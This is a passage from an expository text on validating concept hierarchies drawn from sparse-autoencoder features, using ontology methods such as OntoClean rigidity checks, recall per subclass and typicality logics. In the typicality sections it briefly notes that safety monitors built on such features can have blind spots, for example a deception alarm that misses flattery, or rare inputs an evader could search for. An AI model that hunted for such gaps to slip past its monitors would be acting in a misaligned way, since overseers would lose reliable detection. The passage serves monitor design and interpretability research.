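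Woods wanted builders to state what their links mean. Researchers can do this for a link between two features by recording which relation the link is meant to represent and which tests support that interpretation. OntoSpec, a method for specifying ontologies, has a similar format for concepts. The entry for "all-terrain car" in *Integration of the DOLCE top-level ontology into the OntoSpec methodology* lists metaproperties such as rigidity, followed by statements about the concept, each with a code for the type of property it expresses.

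A record for bird and penguin might look like this. All the figures are invented, and the co-activation counts come from the earlier worked example.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Relation claimed | Subclass-of: every penguin is a bird |
| Origin | The model, layer, SAE and text that produced the two features |
| Extracted hierarchy | The bird feature fires on 190 of 200 penguin passages, and the pair passes the reconstruction condition |
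| Exceptions | The ten passages on which the bird feature is silent, stored in full |
| Representation | A bird probe trained without penguins detects "bird" in 196 of the 200 passages |
| Use | Removing the bird direction makes the model less likely to call a penguin a bird |
| Behaviour | The model agrees that penguins are birds in 49 of 50 wordings |
| Inheritance | The model extends an invented property of birds to penguins, but does not extend flight |
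| Still untested | Penguin chicks; text in other languages |

The entries are more useful together. The probe misses only four passages, so it must detect "bird" in at least six of the ten where the feature is inactive, which suggests absorption. A co-activation score of 0.95 would not show this.

The relation is the hardest entry in the record to support, because co-activation and the reconstruction condition can't distinguish kinds from parts. To help distinguish them, a researcher could tell the model that chickens have an invented property, such as being "daxable", and ask whether roosters and eggs have it too. If the model says yes for roosters and no for eggs, its answers fit subclass-of for rooster and chicken but not for egg and chicken. Even a complete record would support less than an ontologist means by subclass-of, because Guarino and Welty require the link to hold in every possible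 state of affairs, and 200 passages can't show that.

Winnicki and colleagues have done part of this work by using an automated step to label each link with the relation behind it. A full record would also include tests of the network and of the model's answers.

### Roles above kinds

OntoClean's rigidity rule can catch a different mistake. Suppose a researcher extracts a hierarchy from 1,000 passages of crime reporting. A "person" feature fires on 800 passages, a "suspect" feature fires on 900, including some about suspect packages, and both fire on 740. The probability that "suspect" is active given "person" is 740/800, or 0.925, so the 0.9 rule puts person under suspect. In a taxonomy, that link means every person is a suspect. The probability in the other direction is 740/900, or 0.82, so the 0.9 rule misses the correct link, which would put suspect under person.

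The check has three steps:

1. Write down the concept that each feature seems to stand for.
2. Mark each concept as rigid, anti-rigid or neither. Nobody can stop being a person and still exist, but the police can clear any suspect.
3. Flag every link that has an anti-rigid parent and a rigid child.

The link from person (the child) to suspect (the parent) also breaks a rule about dependence. *Using Large Language Models for OntoClean-based Ontology Refinement* (Zhao, Vetter and Aryan, 2024) includes the constraint that if a parent depends on something outside itself, its children must too. A suspect depends on a suspected offence, but a person does not.

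The researcher has to assign these labels based on what the concepts mean, because activations are poor evidence of rigidity. For example, the feature for "suspect" may well fire on a passage about a man the police have cleared, because the passage still concerns suspicion.

A flagged link also needs more care than it would in an ontology. The count of 740 out of 800 is correct, but reading it as subclass-of is wrong. The pattern may come from the narrow choice of text, or the "suspect" feature may respond to police matters in general. The model may also tend to treat people in such passages as suspects, which an auditor would want to know. Deleting the link would remove the evidence, so it would be better to relabel it "occurs with, in crime reports", repeat the count on other text, and test how the model describes people whom nobody has accused.

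Engineers still use these checks on hand-built ontologies. *An Ontology for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), which covers models used to simulate atoms, examines every class for rigidity, identity, unity and dependence, and stores the result with the class. Applying the same checks to SAE features is so far only a proposal.

### Recall for each subclass

Before building an ontology, engineers often write competency questions, which are questions that the finished ontology should be able to answer. An overseer can do the same for a parent feature. For "bird", the questions might be:

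- Does the feature fire on penguins, on ostriches and on kiwis, with a separate figure for each?
- Does it fire on robins and sparrows?
- Does it stay silent on bats, bees and angels?
- Does the model attribute feathers, but not flight, to penguins?

Atypical subclasses should be tested first because the average can hide failures on them, as it does in hidden stratification. Each subclass also needs enough examples. If the feature fires on all 20 of 20 penguin passages, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 passages without a miss, or 15,000 passages for fifty subclasses. A language model could write them, but it might mention beaks and feathers so often that the test becomes too easy.

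Chanin and colleagues' measure of absorption is already a test of this kind, since it checks for individual words that a first-letter feature misses. The test is unusually easy to set up for spelling because a dictionary contains all the words beginning with S. WordNet has a fairly good list of birds, but nobody has a complete list of ways to deceive, so an overseer can report recall only for the subclasses they know about.

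### Typicality logics for neural networks

Typicality logics combine strict rules, such as "every penguin is a bird", with defaults, such as "typical birds fly". Laura Giordano, Valentina Gliozzi, Daniele Theseider Dupré and others have used these logics to describe trained neural networks.

Giordano and Theseider Dupré (2022), in *An ASP approach for reasoning on neural networks*, give each default a weight. A typical bird has wings (50), has feathers (50) and flies (20). A typical penguin is a bird (100), is black (50) and does not fly, which they write as a weight of −70 on flying. Reddy is a red bird that flies. Opus has wings and feathers, can't fly, and is black to degree 0.8. Their scores as birds are

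Reddy: 50 + 50 + 20 = 120

Opus: 50 + 50 + 0 = 100

If Opus also counts as a bird to degree 0.8, their scores as penguins are

Reddy: 100 − 70 = 30

Opus: 0.8 × 100 + 0.8 × 50 = 120

Opus is therefore a slightly less typical bird than Reddy and a much more typical penguin. Opus loses 20 points for being unable to fly, but the default about feathers still applies, so this logic avoids the drowning problem.

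A simple neuron computes the same kind of sum. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and applies a function φ that keeps the total between 0 and 1:

activation = φ(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ)

One can therefore treat each neuron as a concept and each connection as a weighted default. The neuron's activation is the degree to which an input belongs to the concept, and the inputs with the highest activation are its typical members. Alviano, Bartoli and Botta (2024) prove that a network's activations satisfy these defaults.

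The translation turns every connection into a default, so that set contains no strict statements, and the network supplies only the upper layer of the ontology and none of the core. Brachman objected to something similar in networks with unrestricted cancellation. A researcher can add strict statements, and *A framework for Conditional Reasoning in Answer Set Programming* (2025) shows how to combine a logic program with weighted defaults. "Every penguin is a bird" could go in the program and "typical birds fly" among the defaults, but the strict rule would come from the researcher, not the network.

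There are two ways to check a statement about a network. Model checking tests it on a fixed set of inputs. Entailment tests it on every possible input, which is much harder. The published experiments differ greatly in size:

| Method | Network | Inputs covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking | Hidden layers of 1,800, 1,200 and 600 nodes | 1,194 test images | An answer for every reported statement |
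| Entailment | 3 hidden nodes | All valid settings of 17 yes-or-no inputs | The main rule confirmed in under 10 seconds |
| Entailment | Hidden layers of 50 and 25 nodes | More than 10¹³ combinations | Some answers within minutes, others not within hours |
| Entailment | 400 nodes and 38,240 connections, with random weights | Up to 10⁸⁰ combinations | At best, 5 or 6 of 10 networks solved within 30 minutes |

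The network with three hidden nodes had learned to recognise robots that wore a red jacket or had a head and body of the same shape. Giordano and Theseider Dupré confirmed that its typical positive cases satisfied this rule, but that not all of them satisfied versions with one condition removed. The random networks come from *Complexity and scalability of defeasible reasoning in many-valued weighted knowledge bases* (Alviano, Giordano and Theseider Dupré, 2023).

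The two experiments with larger trained networks concern emotions. Alviano and colleagues trained a network to infer emotions from software measurements of 17 facial muscle movements in photographs. They checked whether typical happy faces show the movement that pulls up the corners of the mouth. Of 255 typical cases, all showed it to a degree of at least 2/5, all but one to at least 3/5, and all but 35 to at least 4/5. The strict version of the check, which covers every face to the degree that the network counts it as happy, failed even at 1/5. For surprise, a statement about three movements around the eyes and brows had 54 exceptions among 294 typical cases at the lowest degree.

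Checking entailment can find exceptions that a test set doesn't contain. On the smaller network, model checking found that all 390 typical happy faces in the test set had raised cheeks or raised mouth corners to a degree of at least 3/5, but checking entailment found a combination of muscle movements that broke this rule. *A Conditional and Multi-preferential Approach to Verification and Explanation* (2023) describes a version with yes-or-no inputs, in which 4 of 1,446 typical combinations were exceptions. None of the four occurred in the data. The researchers suggest that such exceptions might be acceptable if the data represent the real world well and mistakes are not too serious. Accepting them would be risky for a safety monitor, because someone trying to evade it could search for these inputs.

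Entailment is far from practical for a language model with billions of weights. Model checking is more promising because it needs only the units that appear in the statement being checked, which could be SAE features. One example question in *A Conditional and Multi-preferential Approach* is whether the most typical penguins belong to the category "bird" to a degree of at least 0.8.

Asking this question would detect soft absorption in the earlier example, where the bird feature weakened from 4 to 1 as the penguin feature strengthened from 1 to 4. Rescaling each feature to a maximum of 1 gives the most typical penguin input a bird score of only 0.25, so the statement fails.

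Typicality statements are less useful for checking whether a parent concept covers its unusual children. "Typical birds fly" is true whatever the network does with penguins, because penguins are not typical birds. Similarly, "typical deception activates the alarm" could be true of a monitor that misses all flattery. Typicality statements suit defaults, but an overseer also needs recall figures for atypical subclasses.

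### Matching features to knowledge graphs

The checks so far require knowing what a feature stands for. In *Using Knowledge Graphs to Measure and Characterize the Interpretability of Deep Learning*, d'Aquin and Klochko try to work this out from a knowledge graph, a database of entities and the relations between them. For each feature, they take the 20 inputs that activate it most and the 20 that activate it least, and look up what the graph records about them. They then train a small decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to tell the two groups apart. The questions approximately define the feature, and the tree's accuracy shows how well the definition fits.

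They first tried this on a model that reads painters' biographies. One unit mainly separated socialist realists from other painters, and its tree was right for 92.5% of the examples. Another mostly separated Italian from Spanish painters, and its tree was right for 95%. Both units came from self-organising maps, which group similar activations together, not from an SAE.

In a larger test, they used a network that predicts the energy needed to form a material, with a dataset of nearly 70,000 materials. Trees that asked only one question had these average accuracies across seven layers:

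| Source of the features | Lowest layer | Highest layer |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| SAE | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Self-organising map | 0.78 | 0.87 |

These figures make all three methods look better than they are because they cover only the best 16 trees for each layer. There are also hundreds of properties to choose from, and one may separate 40 examples partly by chance, so a comparison with randomly grouped inputs would make the scores easier to interpret.

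The method would probably miss absorption too. If a bird feature is inactive on penguins, it is equally inactive on unrelated inputs such as trains, so the 20 least active inputs are unlikely to include many penguins. The tree would then define the feature as "bird" and fit the examples perfectly. Deliberately adding penguins to the low group would combine this method with the exception tests.

Matching has worked less well for a language model. In *Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Reilly, Jiménez-Ruiz and Weyde (2025) used ontologies about academic conferences. People had already identified 174 pairs of matching classes in these ontologies, such as "author" in two of them. The researchers turned each class into a short text, ran it through Gemma 2 2B, and recorded the active SAE features. If the features capture the concepts, matching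 classes should activate similar features.

With English text alone, the correlation between similarity and a true match was 0.09 for short descriptions and 0.18 for longer ones. O'Reilly and colleagues then translated the descriptions into French or Chinese and kept only the features that were active in both languages, averaging their strengths. The correlation rose to between 0.20 and 0.39. Even at 0.39, similarity explains only about 15% of the variation.

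The surviving features are also hard to recognise as concepts. For one "author" class, the three remaining features had automatic labels about the token "Sant", numerical outputs and the letter "N". The labels may be bad, or the features may respond to the wording of the descriptions, which contained phrases such as "SubClassOf". O'Reilly and colleagues interpret the higher correlations as a sign that averaging removes information specific to one language. Their test concerns classes that mean the same thing, so it gives little evidence about links between parent and child classes.

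### Relabelling a link does not change the network

An ontologist who finds "engine" classified as a kind of "car" can replace the is-a link with part-of, and every program that uses the ontology will then draw the right conclusions.

A researcher who adds the missing link from penguin to bird in a feature graph changes only the graph. The bird feature still does not fire on penguins, so a monitor that relies on it will still miss them. Training a new SAE may produce a bird feature that fires on penguins, but it does not change the network. If the network itself represents penguins badly, the researcher has to train or edit the network and then extract the hierarchy again to see what changed.

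Link records also go out of date faster than an ontology does. "Bird" can keep its meaning through many versions of an ontology, but a new SAE has a new dictionary, in which the old bird feature may have split or disappeared. The researcher would have to retest every link that an overseer relies on.

### Experts and language models as annotators

Checks on metaproperties are also difficult because experts disagree about the labels. In an experiment that Völker reports in *AEON*, three people experienced with OntoClean labelled an ontology of 266 concepts. All three agreed on whether a concept was rigid in only 46% of cases. They would have agreed on about 37% if each had assigned the same proportion of rigid labels at random. Two annotators considered "island" rigid, for example, but the third pointed out that the tide can turn an island into a peninsula. The label for "Dalai Lama" depends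 on whether one believes in reincarnation.

The annotators worked for four to six hours, or a little over a minute per concept. Some experts had estimated that doing the job properly would take a month. Even at the faster rate, one person would need about 47 years of full-time work to label Qwen-Scope's five million features for one model. The roughly 2,100 features in Grandien and colleagues' graph for an ordinary SAE would take about a week. A person could therefore check a small hierarchy, or the most important branches of a large one.

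Language models could do the labelling much faster. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to label two ontologies, one of them a small teaching example about pizza. They ran each combination of ontology, model and prompt 30 times. GPT-3.5 was wrong about identity and unity in 60% to 70% of cases. GPT-4 was wrong about rigidity and identity in only about 4%, and newer models may do better. At GPT-4's error rate, about 8% of links would have a wrong rigidity label on at least one end if the errors were independent, which is accurate enough for choosing which links a person should review.

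The result may not carry over to neural features. The models gave usable answers only when they were shown the classes in a hierarchy, and in a neural graph the hierarchy itself needs checking. A model shown "person" under "suspect" might adjust its rigidity labels to fit. It would be safer to ask about each concept separately, providing a definition and some of the texts on which the feature fires. The texts matter because the feature's name may be wrong. If a feature labelled "person" actually fires on job titles, a language model given only the name will wrongly mark the feature as rigid, even if it applies the concept of rigidity correctly.
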